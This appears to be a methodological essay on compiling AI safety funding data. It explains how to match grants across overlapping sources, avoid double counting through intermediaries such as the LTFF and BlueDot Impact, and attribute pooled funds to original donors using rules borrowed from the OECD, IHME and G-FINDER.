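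It also needs dates, because projects change sponsors. The AI Objectives Institute received SFF money through the Foresight Institute in 2021, through the Goodly Institute in 2023 and under its own name in 2024. Ashgro sponsored the research group Timaeus in 2023 and 2024, and Timaeus had its own charity by 2025. When a project leaves, its sponsor may transfer the remaining balance to the new charity and report the transfer as a grant. Ashgro would then appear to have funded Timaeus, although the money was already part of the project's budget.

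Some grants go to two charities. SFF's 2025 list has $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half to Ashgro, so each should have received $296,500 and neither charity's records will contain the full amount. One 2024 grant also had two donors. The Future of Life Institute gave $209,000 and Blake Borgeson gave $24,000, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute was to get two thirds of the money and the University of Massachusetts Amherst one third. If both donors split their gifts in that ratio, the single row describes four payments, $139,333 and $69,667 from the Future of Life Institute and $16,000 and $8,000 from Borgeson.

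Funds that outside organizations manage need the same treatment. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four AI companies and several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, as supporters of its AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing. A compiler looking for these contributions in the donors' records should search for both Meridian and the fund.

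Separate columns for the project and the legal recipient are practical because the legal recipient is better for matching against tax filings, while the project is better for describing what the money paid for.

### Trace as a test case

Trace is a hard test for any matching procedure because its sources overlap heavily. Manifund lists 23 sources in use and two more that it plans to add. SFF's list and Tallinn's list both cover Tallinn's giving. The Future of Life Institute's list and its Form 990 both cover the institute's grants. Two of the five similar databases that *Announcing Trace* mentions, grantmaking.ai and the Donations List, are also among Trace's sources. A grant can therefore enter Trace from the funder's list and again from a database that copied it.

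Manifund does not document whether or how Trace removes duplicates, either on its page about the sources or in the launch post. The code is public, so a programmer can check whether it contains a matching step.

Manifund seems to avoid some double counting in its estimates. Trace lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving as $15.0m in 2025 and $25.0m in 2026. Most of this is a lump estimate, but the totals also include individual grants. The totals would probably not be so round if Manifund had added these grants to a separate estimate, so the lump sum seems to cover only the gap between the known grants and the estimated total. That would prevent double counting within one funder's total, but not when the same payment appears in two sources.

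The grants that the Future of Life Institute made through SFF in 2023 are a good way to test for this. There were four, worth $1.548m:

| Project | Institute's grant | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $162,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | Founders Pledge |
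| The Future Society | $365,000 | The Future Society |

Each of the four grants could reach Trace three times, through SFF's list, the institute's list and the institute's Form 990. With no matching, their $1.548m total would become $4.64m. Suppose instead that a program merges records with the same recipient and amount, and that both lists use the project's name while the Form 990 uses the charity's. The program would catch every copy of the grant to The Future Society, but it would leave a second record of each of the other three grants from the Form 990, overstating the total by $1.18m.

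Anyone can run this test, because Manifund offers all of Trace's grants as a download. Manifund also has a page for submitting corrections. The test works best on the complete download, because filtering for AI safety first might hide one of two copies of the same grant. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate, so the two copies could have different labels.

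Sorting the records is a quick way to find other errors. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced another collection of grants from effective altruism funders. Within three days, sorting by amount had led one reader to notice that the smallest grants looked like the results of a processing error, and sorting by date had led another to notice that Coefficient Giving's grants stopped in September. Foerster fixed both problems.

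### Why the amounts often differ

Two correct records of the same grant may have different amounts, most often because the grant covers several years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces Coefficient Giving's entry for a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, under the single date of September 2025. If Coefficient pays it in equal annual payments, a record of payments will list about $9.56m a year. Such a grant typically appears as one large unmatched entry in the funder's list and several smaller ones to the same recipient in the filings. Adding up the smaller entries will usually reveal the match, although the last payment may be years away.

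Matching pledges are another reason records of the same money can differ. In an SFF round, a funder can pledge to match outside donations to a recipient up to a stated amount, as Longterm Wiki explains. SFF's list marks these pledges and shows them next to the ordinary grants. Adding up the 2026 entries splits Tallinn's $34.10m into $25.1m in ordinary grants and $9.0m in marked pledges, so about 14% of the round's $63.13m depends on what other people give. The evaluator METR is listed with $775,000 plus a pledge of up to $1,426,000, so its records may eventually show anything from $775,000 to $2.2m. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* adds a $500,000 pledge from 2025 to a grant of $1,535,000 and shows the total as a $2m grant. A compiler should keep pledges in a separate column until there is evidence of payment.

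The gap can be much larger for a new funder. Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026, as cited by Manifund, that the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815m across all its programs, approved over $750m in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200m. All three figures can be right, and a recipient's accounts might match any of them, depending on when the recipient counts a promised grant as income.

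Funders also revise their lists after publication. SFF announced its 2026 Main Round on September 30 with $64.58m in recommendations and had reduced the total to $63.13m by October 15. Coefficient's list for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund showed $97.0m for 2025 in mid-September 2026 and $85.0m two weeks later. Manifund concludes that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. If a grant moves from one fund's list to another, a compilation can miss it by using a new copy of the first list and an old copy of the second, or count it twice by using an old copy of the first and a new copy of the second. Individual amounts change too. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, Open Philanthropy updated the amount of an April 2024 grant fifteen months later. The compiler should download related lists on the same day and keep dated copies.

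### Missing records

Researchers cannot match a payment to a record that nobody has published. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $160m for Resolution, an organization that Timaeus had merged with. Manifund calls this Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, but it does not appear in Coefficient's public database. Neither does a grant of more than $70m over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, or $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three grants total at least $240m, about as much as Coefficient's main AI safety fund listed for 2026 up to mid-October.

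Smaller funders' lists have gaps as well. EA Funds' public database lists 700 Long-Term Future Fund grants, worth $30.6m, while its payout chart shows 823, worth $35.5m. BlueDot Impact reported 1,181 "rapid grants" worth $3.50m on November 1, but its searchable list had only 851, worth $2.09m.

Gaps like these also distort trends. The *Grants data fact sheet* from Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on US philanthropy, warns that the available records for a funder vary from year to year and may not cover all its grants. An apparent increase in giving may only mean that more records became available.

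When a record is missing, the compiler can mistake an intermediary for an original donor. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71m in total. Coefficient's three-year grant accounts for $25.6m of that, which leaves $45.4m to trace. Some of it may come from earlier Coefficient grants and some from donors who have published nothing. If the compiler can't match the grants BlueDot makes to an incoming payment and credits them to BlueDot itself, the table will wrongly show BlueDot as an independent funder. The original donor should stay "unknown", with a note of which lists the compiler searched and when.

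## Removing double counting from field totals

A compiler who has linked successive payments of the same money still has to decide where along each chain to count it. There are three workable choices:

- Entry count: add up what original donors pay out, whether to an intermediary or straight to a project, and leave out every later payment.
- Endpoint count: add up the endpoint grants and leave out every payment into an intermediary.
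- Netting: take the grants that each funder on the list made, subtract what that funder received from other funders on the list, and add up the results.

### How the three totals fit together

In a hypothetical field, one large donor gives $4m directly to a project and $10m to a pooled fund. Small donors, who are not on the compiler's list of funders, give the fund another $2m. The fund spends $1m on its own costs, grants $6m to projects and $2m to a regranting program, and holds $3m at the end of the year. The regranting program spends $0.1m on its own costs, grants $1.5m to projects, and holds $0.4m.

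| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gross total | $14m + $2m + $8m + $1.5m | $25.5m |
| Entry count | $4m + $10m + $2m | $16m |
| Endpoint count | $4m + $6m + $1.5m | $11.5m |
| Netting | $14m + ($8m − $10m) + ($1.5m − $2m) | $11.5m |

Netting gives the same total as the endpoint count here because a grant between two listed funders is counted once as a grant made and once as money received, so it cancels out. Only grants to recipients outside the group remain. The fund's own result is correctly negative, at −$2m, because it took in $2m from unlisted donors, spent $1m and added $3m to its balance.

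The two methods give different answers when an intermediary's grants are missing from the list. Suppose the compiler knows that the regranting program is an intermediary but has no record of its grants. The endpoint count falls to $10m, because it excludes the fund's $2m payment to the program and the program's own grants are unknown. Netting gives $12m, because it treats the program as if it were a project. The correct figure is $11.5m, so netting is $0.5m too high and the endpoint count is $1.5m too low. Netting is therefore the safer method when intermediaries publish incomplete lists.

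An identity links the entry and endpoint counts:

money in = endpoint grants + intermediaries' costs and fees + rise in balances held

In the example, $16m = $11.5m + $1.1m + $3.4m. With real data, the equation also needs investment income on the left and intermediaries' grants outside AI safety on the right.

Changes in fund balances explain most of the gap between the entry and endpoint counts in any one year, and balances can rise or fall. Paying out the $3.7m that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) still held when it closed adds to the endpoint count for 2026 but not to the entry count. Over the life of a fund that ends with no money left, the two totals differ only by its costs and investment income.

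The most extreme case in AI safety is Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a widely used estimate updated in January 2025, values the gift at $665m and leaves it out of the chart of yearly funding. An entry count would put the whole gift in 2021, where it would far exceed every other source, while an endpoint count would spread it over the years in which the institute spends it. Omitting the gift keeps the 2021 bar readable, but the chart includes a separate $25m donation to the same institute, so it does not follow either rule consistently.

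### GiveWell's two totals

GiveWell publishes figures for both sides of the identity. It funds global health, but I use it as the example because few AI safety intermediaries publish figures as complete. GiveWell's *Metrics 2024* gives the first three rows below, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds raised | $355.1m | $414.9m |
| Funds directed to programs | $197.5m | $397.0m |
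| Operating costs | $18.8m | $21.4m |
| Implied change in money held or promised | +$138.8m | −$3.4m |

Giving grew 17% in 2024 when measured by funds raised, but doubled when measured by funds directed. Both figures are right, and they differ mostly because of a 2023 decision to spread grants over a longer period. GiveWell raised $18m more than it directed in 2024, yet the identity shows that the amount it had left to grant probably fell slightly, before investment income. This fall isn't visible in the first two rows.

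The qualification "held or promised" is needed because GiveWell counts promised money as funds raised. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed $300m for 2023 to 2025, and GiveWell recognized $100m of it as funds raised in each year. In 2024 GiveWell directed only $45.3m of Open Philanthropy's money to programs. Open Philanthropy pays most of its grants directly to the charities, so GiveWell never held much of the remainder. A compiler who adds GiveWell's funds raised to a list of Open Philanthropy's actual payments would count the same money twice, once when it was promised and again when it was paid.

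The identity holds if every amount is recorded when committed or every amount is recorded when paid, but not if the two are mixed. GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it makes the commitment. McAleese does the same, and explains that Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary because of grants such as $11m over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. If a funder records a three-year, $15m commitment in full but the recipient records only the $5m it receives in the first year, netting leaves $10m in the total even though the recipient will regrant it later.

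GiveWell used to publish a single figure called "money moved". It usually counted donations in the year it raised them, but sometimes counted unrestricted donations in the year it granted them out. GiveWell dropped the figure because it was hard to produce and to keep consistent from year to year.

### Which funder loses the grant

When one listed funder makes a grant to another, the grant can be removed from either funder's row. The total is the same either way, but the choice determines which funder is credited with the money.

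McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's side. Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1m in 2023, and McAleese estimates that the fund made about $4.3m of AI safety grants that year. If all of the $3.1m went to AI safety, the two options are:

| | Open Philanthropy, for this money | LTFF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from Open Philanthropy's row | $0 | $4.3m | $4.3m |
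| Remove it from the LTFF's row | $3.1m | $1.2m | $4.3m |

McAleese's choice is fine for the size of the field, but it credits the LTFF with Open Philanthropy's money.

The correction also needs to cover every pair of funders in the chart. McAleese notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has given to the LTFF too, but describes removing only Open Philanthropy's grants. SFF's two grants to the fund in 2021 came to $2.09m. If they are still in SFF's row, the chart counts that money twice. McAleese handled another overlap by including Lightspeed Grants' grants in SFF's total rather than in a separate row.

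Government programs can also contain private money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20m for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5m came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese reports this but includes the full $10m a year in a separate estimate of academic funding. Adding that estimate to Open Philanthropy's grants would double-count up to $5m over the two years.

Field totals also need to exclude money that recipients returned. The FTX Future Fund collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, and many recipients of its later grants had to give the money back. McAleese counts only grants made up to August 2022, about $32m, and warns that even this may be too high if the fund never paid some of them. A compiler with better records would subtract each refund from the original grant.

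Grants that GiveWell recommends and Open Philanthropy pays for appear in both organizations' lists. Two people who compiled funding for all the causes that effective altruists support removed this overlap differently. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco Rubens, 2025), which updates a 2022 compilation by Tyler Maule, deletes these grants from Open Philanthropy's list. Maule, as Rubens understands it, deleted any GiveWell grant that had Open Philanthropy among its donors, which removes too much when other donors also contributed.

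For example, GiveWell recommended a 2024 grant of about $13.4m to the Malaria Consortium for bed nets in Ondo State, Nigeria. GiveWell's totals by program imply that Open Philanthropy paid $9.4m of this and other donors paid $4.0m.

- Deleting GiveWell's entry for the whole grant leaves Open Philanthropy's $9.4m and loses the other donors' $4.0m.
- Deleting Open Philanthropy's entry leaves the full $13.4m, but credits all of it to GiveWell.
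- Reducing GiveWell's entry by $9.4m leaves $9.4m for Open Philanthropy and $4.0m for the others, which gets both the total and the credit right.

Rubens's method is therefore better for calculating a total. The last option is better for attribution but takes more work, because someone has to find each donor's share of each grant.

Rubens later added yearly totals for Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, two organizations that advise wealthy donors. This made the data more complete, but the totals don't list recipients, so nobody can subtract the money already counted elsewhere. One reader suggested adding national fundraising groups. Another pointed out that many of these groups send their money through organizations such as GiveWell, so listing both would count that money twice.

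### Counting at the first payment or the last

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, uses an entry count for a similar group of funders. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, estimate that about $1.2 billion moved in 2024. They count money when a donor gives it directly to an organization's accounts, but only if it is going somewhere that an impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded. This condition reduces Founders Pledge's figure from $222m to $140m by limiting what the total covers, not by removing double counting.

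Moore and Hoeijmakers' figures for individual organizations suggest that they applied the rule carefully. They put GiveWell at about $240m, although it raised $415m. Individual donors gave $243.7m of that through GiveWell's own accounts, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy, other fundraising groups, or individuals who paid the charities directly. If they had used the full $415m, they would have counted Open Philanthropy's $108m twice.

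The same memo lists $17m for The Life You Can Save, a fundraiser for charities that fight poverty. The categories in the fundraiser's *Money Moved 2024* add up to $20.7m, including $16.7m in gifts to its US and Australian organizations. Much of the rest is money that donors gave directly to charities after hearing about them from the fundraiser. The total excludes gifts made through GiveWell, even those from donors the fundraiser knows it influenced. A field total can include a gift only once, even if two fundraisers both deserve some credit for it.

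An entry count still needs a rule for shared payment systems. Moore and Hoeijmakers list Giving Green, a climate charity evaluator, as moving more than $10m through Giving What We Can's donation system, and Giving What We Can as moving $40m. Their definition assigns money to the organization whose account received it, so the money for Giving Green should be in only one of those figures.

Jaan Tallinn instead reports his giving when it reaches the final recipients. His donations funded $51m of endpoint grants in 2024, and he separately lists another $2.0m for administration and philanthropic software. This separation is unusually helpful because a compiler can use the $51m for an endpoint count and add the $2.0m to see what the grants cost him. An entry count could be even higher if an intermediary still held some of his money at the end of the year.

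Tallinn appears to date grants by the year of the decision. When he reported more than $4m of endpoint grants for the first quarter of 2025, he left out grants from 2024 that had been slow to reach their recipients. He also kept a pledge of at least $10m to SFF's 2025 round separate from that total, because the money had not yet been granted to anyone.

The compiler should not list Tallinn's $51m in a table alongside SFF's own total for 2024, which Manifund gives as $41m, because much of it is the same money. The compiler can either keep Tallinn's figure and subtract his part of SFF's, or keep SFF's figure and add only what he gave through other channels.

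### General support and the case of BlueDot Impact

The methods so far assume that an organization either passes a grant on or spends it. BlueDot Impact does both, and it can use its three-year general support grant from Coefficient for either. Good Ventures records that grant as $25,649,888. BlueDot had made $9.15m of grants by November 1, 2026.

Let *x* be the part of BlueDot's $9.15m that came from Coefficient's grant. If a compiler has Coefficient's list and BlueDot's list, the correct total for these records is:

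$25.65m + $9.15m − *x*

BlueDot regranted $9.15m in total, so *x*, the part that came from Coefficient, is at most $9.15m. It could also be zero, because BlueDot raised about $45.4m from other gifts, almost five times the total it regranted.

| Treatment | Total for the two lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add both lists | $34.80m | Right only if *x* is zero |
| Drop BlueDot's grants | $25.65m | Right only if *x* is $9.15m |
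| Drop Coefficient's grant | $9.15m | Too low by at least $16.5m |
| Subtract *x* | $25.65m to $34.80m | Right, but *x* is unknown |

McAleese's rule, if applied mechanically to BlueDot, would drop Coefficient's grant. The rule works for the LTFF because the fund regrants nearly all the money it receives. Applying it to BlueDot would remove at least $16.5m that is counted nowhere else, because BlueDot spent that money on its own work or has yet to spend or receive it.

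Simple netting makes the same mistake, giving BlueDot a result of $9.15m − $25.65m = −$16.5m. In the hypothetical pooled fund, the negative result came from costs and unspent money, which an endpoint count is meant to exclude. BlueDot's negative result also includes the cost of teaching people about AI safety, which is endpoint spending. The remedy is to record BlueDot as two organizations, a school and a grantmaker, and to subtract only the money that moves from Coefficient to the grantmaker.

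The $71m that BlueDot has raised in total does not narrow the range for *x*. Dividing BlueDot's grants in proportion to its income would make *x* about $3.3m, but that assumes the money mixed evenly. An entry count can avoid the problem by including all $71m and excluding BlueDot's grants. To do this, the compiler needs to know which gifts make up the $71m, since some may already be in the compilation under the donors' names.

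Payment dates could narrow the range a little. If Coefficient pays in three equal installments of $8.55m and had paid only one by November 2026, *x* could be at most $8.55m. If it had paid two, the limit would stay at $9.15m.

Whether a yearly table double counts money also depends on the grants' dates. Coefficient made its commitment in 2025, but BlueDot made nearly all of its grants in 2026. A table that dates grants by commitment lists Coefficient's money under 2025 and BlueDot's grants under 2026, so neither year's total counts this money twice, but the combined total for both years may.

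Earmarked money, such as the separate grant that came with Coefficient's career-transition program, is much easier to handle. The compiler can subtract whatever BlueDot regrants from that money and treat the rest as BlueDot's costs or unspent balance. Subtracting all of BlueDot's career transition grants, which totaled $5.65m by November 1, would be wrong because BlueDot launched them in May, four months before the handover.

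A compiler making these subtractions should use the current version of each record. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) lists an earlier grant at about $4.98m over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists the same grant at $2.47m and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. Subtracting the old amount from a total that contains the new one would remove about $2.5m too much.

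### How much double counting there is in the main funder table

Manifund expects overlap between the rows of its funder table to make little difference to the overall picture. It names two overlaps, one of which involves BlueDot, whose figure for 2025 is zero. The other is the $1.75m that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted through Manifund that year, which is 0.3% of the 2025 column's total of about $566m.

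The column for 2026 consists partly of forecasts and adds up to about $1.85 billion. The possible overlaps are larger:

| Money that may be in two rows | Most that could repeat |
|---|---|
| Coefficient to BlueDot | $11m |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund through Manifund, to November 1 | $2.8m |
| LTFF through Lightcone Commons | $2m |
| LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund | $0.9m |
| Total | $16.7m |

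Even if all of this is double counted, it is 0.9% of the column. A stricter test assumes that every dollar from BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Lightcone Commons came from another row. Removing those five rows would cut the total by $108m, or about 6%. This overstates the double counting, since Lightcone Commons has funders with no row of their own, but the result still supports Manifund's judgment about the total.

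Longview is a bigger uncertainty. The table lists it at $200m for 2026, which is 11% of that year's total. If the table also includes some of Longview's clients under another name, the overlap could be larger than all the others combined.

The difference between commitments and published grants is even larger. Manifund's 2026 figure for Coefficient is $1 billion, the amount Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks. By mid-October, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund uses for its 2025 figure had listed only $286.9m for 2026. Part of the gap is money for the rest of the year and grants missing from Coefficient's database, and some of the $1 billion may be for risks other than AI. Checking the $1 billion figure therefore matters more than removing $17m of repeated grants.

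Cumulative totals need more care than yearly ones because the money has had time to pass through more intermediaries. Trace's $3.5 billion is best treated as a gross total unless its code subtracts grants between funders, since Manifund describes no such step.

### Rules from other fields

Organizations that track funding for health aid, medical research and human rights have dealt with the same double-counting problem for years, and their written rules differ in ways that matter for an organization like BlueDot.

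The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington tracks aid for health in poorer countries. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2023* (2024) gives each flow a source (the original donor), a channel (the agency that pays the recipient country) and a recipient. When IHME adds up a government aid agency's payments, it excludes transfers to other channels it tracks, such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

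This method subtracts transfers from the payer's total, as McAleese did. The separate source column fixes the main problem with that subtraction, because the government that supplied the money still gets credit even though the payment appears in the Global Fund's row. IHME estimates grantmakers' staff time and program management costs separately, since lists of grants do not include them.

For United Nations agencies, which do their own work, IHME counts yearly spending on health from both core budgets and voluntary contributions. A compiler who treated BlueDot this way would drop Coefficient's grant and count everything BlueDot spent in the year, on courses as well as grants, without needing to know *x*. The method requires accounts that separate BlueDot's work on AI safety from its work on biosecurity, and accounts usually appear long after the grants do.

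Policy Cures Research runs G-FINDER, a survey of funding for research on neglected diseases and other global health problems. Much of this money goes through product development partnerships, nonprofits that pay laboratories and companies to develop medicines. Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* describes two views in the survey's data portal. The default "direct" view includes money paid into intermediaries and leaves out what they pay onward. The "indirect" view, added in 2022, does the reverse. Both views include payments that go straight from a funder to a developer.

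The direct and indirect views are close to an entry count and an endpoint count, respectively, and Policy Cures Research warns that their totals differ substantially. Some intermediaries report few or none of their onward grants, so the indirect total is too low. The gaps in the LTFF's and BlueDot's lists would also make an indirect total for AI safety too low. The direct view would count Coefficient's $25.65m, and the indirect view would count BlueDot's $9.15m. The indirect figure alone would not show that BlueDot also runs courses.

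The simplest rule is to remove any grant that one foundation in the data makes to another. *Advancing Human Rights*, a yearly study by Candid and Human Rights Funders Network of foundations that fund human rights, uses this rule. It reports $4.1 billion of grants for 2019, after removing 341 grants worth $104 million in total. Most of these were for regranting or for building up the recipient foundation. Removing a grant for regranting is right if the recipient's own grants are in the data. But a grant that a foundation spends on its staff or computers never becomes a second grant, so removing it makes the total too low.

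The error is at most $104m, about 2.5% of the money before the removal, so the simplification is reasonable for human rights funding. It would be a poor rule for AI safety, where a single general support grant to BlueDot could make the total at least $16.5m too low.

IHME's rule suits AI safety data best. It keeps the original donor separate from the organization that made the last payment, and it deals sensibly with charities that both spend and regrant. Compilers can use the grant lists of the LTFF and other funds that pass on almost everything to apply the rule to them. For mixed organizations such as BlueDot, compilers should publish a range until the accounts are available, then use yearly spending.

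G-FINDER's practice of publishing two totals is also worth copying. The entry count is the better estimate of what donors gave in a year, and the endpoint count is the better estimate of what reached projects. The entry count is also available sooner. IHME, for example, could estimate health aid by source up to 2023 but by recipient country only up to 2022. If a compiler publishes both totals, readers can use the identity to check whether costs and balances plausibly account for the difference. A gap too large to explain that way points to a missing intermediary or a grant counted twice.

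## Dividing a pooled fund among its donors

Once a compiler has removed the double counting, a pooled fund's grants appear in the total only once, but still under the fund's name. To credit the original donors instead, the compiler needs an attribution share for each donor, the fraction of the fund's grants credited to them. The compiler cannot get these shares from bank records, because the fund mixed the money before granting any of it, and so has to choose a rule for setting them and state it.

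### The proportional rule

The simplest rule credits each donor with a share of every grant equal to their share of the fund's income. If a donor gave $2m of a fund's $10m, the rule credits them with $100,000 of a $500,000 grant and 20% of every other grant, including any they dislike.

Aid statisticians use the same rule on a much larger scale. Governments pay large sums into agencies such as the World Food Programme, which pool the money and spend it in many countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes aid statistics, estimates how much of each government's money reached each country. The method in OECD's *Resources for reporting development finance statistics* (2024) has three steps:

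1. Find the percentage of an agency's yearly spending that went to each country, counting only "core" money, which donors gave without a set purpose.
2. Multiply that percentage by a donor's core contribution to the agency in the same year.
3. Repeat for every agency and add up the results.

If the World Food Programme spends 10% of its core money in Sudan, a government that contributed $50m gets credit for $5m of aid to Sudan.

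This calculation starts from what the donor gave, because the OECD's statistics measure donors' effort. A compiler can also start from what the recipient got, but the result will differ if the fund grants more or less than its income. Suppose a donor supplies $5m of a fund's $10m, and the fund grants only $8m that year, 10% of it to one project. The project's share of the donor's gift is 10% of $5m, or $0.5m. The donor's share of the project's $0.8m grant is half, or $0.4m. The $0.5m belongs in an entry count because it includes money that the fund kept or spent on itself, while the $0.4m belongs in an endpoint count.

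The proportional rule needs only two lists, the fund's income and its grants, and the shares always add up to 100%. The rule also stops donors from claiming the grants that went well and leaving the rest to others. But the OECD warns that a year's spending never exactly matches that year's contributions. Development banks may take three years or more to draw on a promised contribution, and restrictions on some of the money mean that not every donor pays for every activity.

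Another difficulty is missing data. The OECD can make the calculation for about 20 agencies a year, which receive about 90% of the money that governments give to multilateral agencies. The UK government's *UK Imputed multilateral share estimates quality report* says that in 2014, 18% of British core funding went to organizations that had not reported their projects to the database. Statisticians put this money under "developing country, unspecified" in the table of countries, but under "multisector aid" in the table of sectors. Multisector aid is a real category, and the extra money raised it to 20% of British core funding, compared with 7% of all multilateral aid. A compiler of AI safety grants would make the same mistake by entering untraced money under "individual donors" instead of in a separate column.

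### Earmarks, old money and averages

The compiler also has to decide what counts as the fund's income, which can matter a lot when a fund carries money over from one year to the next. In a hypothetical fund that starts empty and has no costs, donor A gives $4m and donor B gives $1m in the first year, and the fund grants $2m. In the second year, A gives nothing and B gives $2m, half of it earmarked for a particular project. The fund grants $4m, including the earmarked $1m, and ends the year with $1m.

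| Rule for the second year's $4m of grants | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the year's income | $0 | $4.00m |
| Proportional to all the money in the fund | $1.92m | $2.08m |
| Earmarks first, then proportional to the rest of the fund | $1.80m | $2.20m |
| Oldest money first | $2.40m | $1.60m |
| Proportional to two years' income | $2.29m | $1.71m |

Using only the year's income would credit B with $0.4m of grants in the first year and $4m in the second, although B gave only $3m altogether. The OECD's version avoids this error by dividing up each donor's contribution, so the credited amounts can never add up to more than the donor gave.

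The compiler can fix the problem by including the fund's carried-over balance. In the example this was $3m, of which $2.4m was A's and $0.6m was B's. Adding B's new $2m brings the fund to $5m, of which A supplied 48%. With this method the compiler never credits donors with more than they gave, but needs the fund's income and balance for every year since it opened.

When a donor earmarks money for something specific, it is right to assign that money to its target before dividing the rest of the fund proportionally. Aid statisticians do this too. According to OECD's *ODA* (2024), when a government hires a multilateral agency to run a program, the money typically counts as the government's own direct aid, and only core contributions are divided proportionally. The adjustment can be large. In 2014, more than 60% of British aid passed through multilateral organizations, but core contributions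 to them made up only 41.7% of British aid, so at least 30% of the money they handled for Britain was earmarked.

A fund might have supported the same project without the earmark, in which case the donor has only freed up the fund's other money. The next section deals with that problem. An earmark is still better evidence of who paid for a project than an average is.

The compiler can treat the oldest money as spent first, the way many businesses account for stock in a warehouse. This suits funds that hold large balances, because past donors keep getting credit until their money is gone. It also suits donors who gave only once, since the compiler can say when their gift ran out. But credit can switch from one donor to another mid-year, so two similar grants made a week apart may be attributed to different donors. The method also requires the date of every gift, which few funds publish.

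Averaging contributions over several years helps when a fund's income is uneven. Otherwise, a donor who commits $6m every third year would appear to provide most of the fund's money one year and none for the next two. The OECD uses a two-year moving average in its climate statistics to reduce yearly swings, but it averages the share of an international organization's spending that addresses climate, not donors' contributions. An average is also useful when nobody knows the fund's balance. However, it reacts slowly, so a donor who has stopped giving keeps getting credit for a while and a new donor gets too little.

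A sensible default is to take out earmarked money first, then divide the rest among donors in proportion to each donor's share of all the money in the fund. If the fund's balance is unknown, a two- or three-year average is the best substitute.

### When funds give to funds

A fund's income often includes grants from other funds. Applying the proportional rule once would credit those funds as donors, so the compiler has to apply it again to each of them. In a simple chain, the compiler multiplies the shares. If a donor supplied 40% of one fund, and that fund supplied 25% of a second, the donor is credited with 10% of the second fund's grants.

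Chains of grants can also loop back to an earlier fund. Lightcone Commons, the platform that coordinates grants for several funders, allows its evaluators to recommend any organization, so a fund that pays into one round could receive a grant from the next. Tracing the money around such a loop one grant at a time would never end, but simple algebra gives each donor's share.

Suppose three organizations get their income from two original donors and from each other:

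| Organization | From donor A | From donor B | From the pooled fund | From the regranting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | 80% | | | 20% |
| Regranting program | | 50% | 50% | |
| Student fund | | | 50% | 50% |

The pooled fund and the regranting program give to each other, and neither donor has given the student fund anything directly. Let *f*, *p* and *s* be the fractions of the pooled fund's, the program's and the student fund's money that came from A. Each row of the table becomes an equation:

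- *f* = 0.8 + 0.2*p*
- *p* = 0.5*f*
- *s* = 0.5*f* + 0.5*p*

Putting the equation for *p* into the one for *f* gives *f* = 0.8 + 0.1*f*, so *f* = 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 8/9. Then *p* is 4/9 and *s* is 2/3. Donor A therefore supplied two thirds of the student fund's money and B supplied one third.

With dozens of organizations it is easier to let a spreadsheet do the work, using two matrices, which are just tables of numbers. The matrix *R* contains the shares that came directly from original donors, and *Q* contains the shares that came from other intermediaries. In the example, with the organizations in the same order as above:

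| Row | *R*: from A, B | *Q*: from pooled fund, program, student fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Regranting program | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Student fund | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

*R* alone gives the money that came straight from a donor. Multiplying *Q* by *R* gives the money that passed through one other intermediary on the way, multiplying by *Q* again gives the money that passed through two, and so on. Adding these results gives the full attribution shares. For the student fund, the sum settles down quickly:

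| Other intermediaries traced through | Credited to A | Credited to B | Not yet traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 32.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

A single calculation gives the last row directly:

attribution shares = *R* + *QR* + *Q*²*R* + … = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*

*I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the superscript −1 means the matrix inverse. In the example, the student fund's row of the inverse is 5/6, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying by *R* gives 5/6 × 0.8 = 2/3 for A and 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 for B, matching the equations. Most spreadsheets can do both steps with the functions MINVERSE and MMULT.

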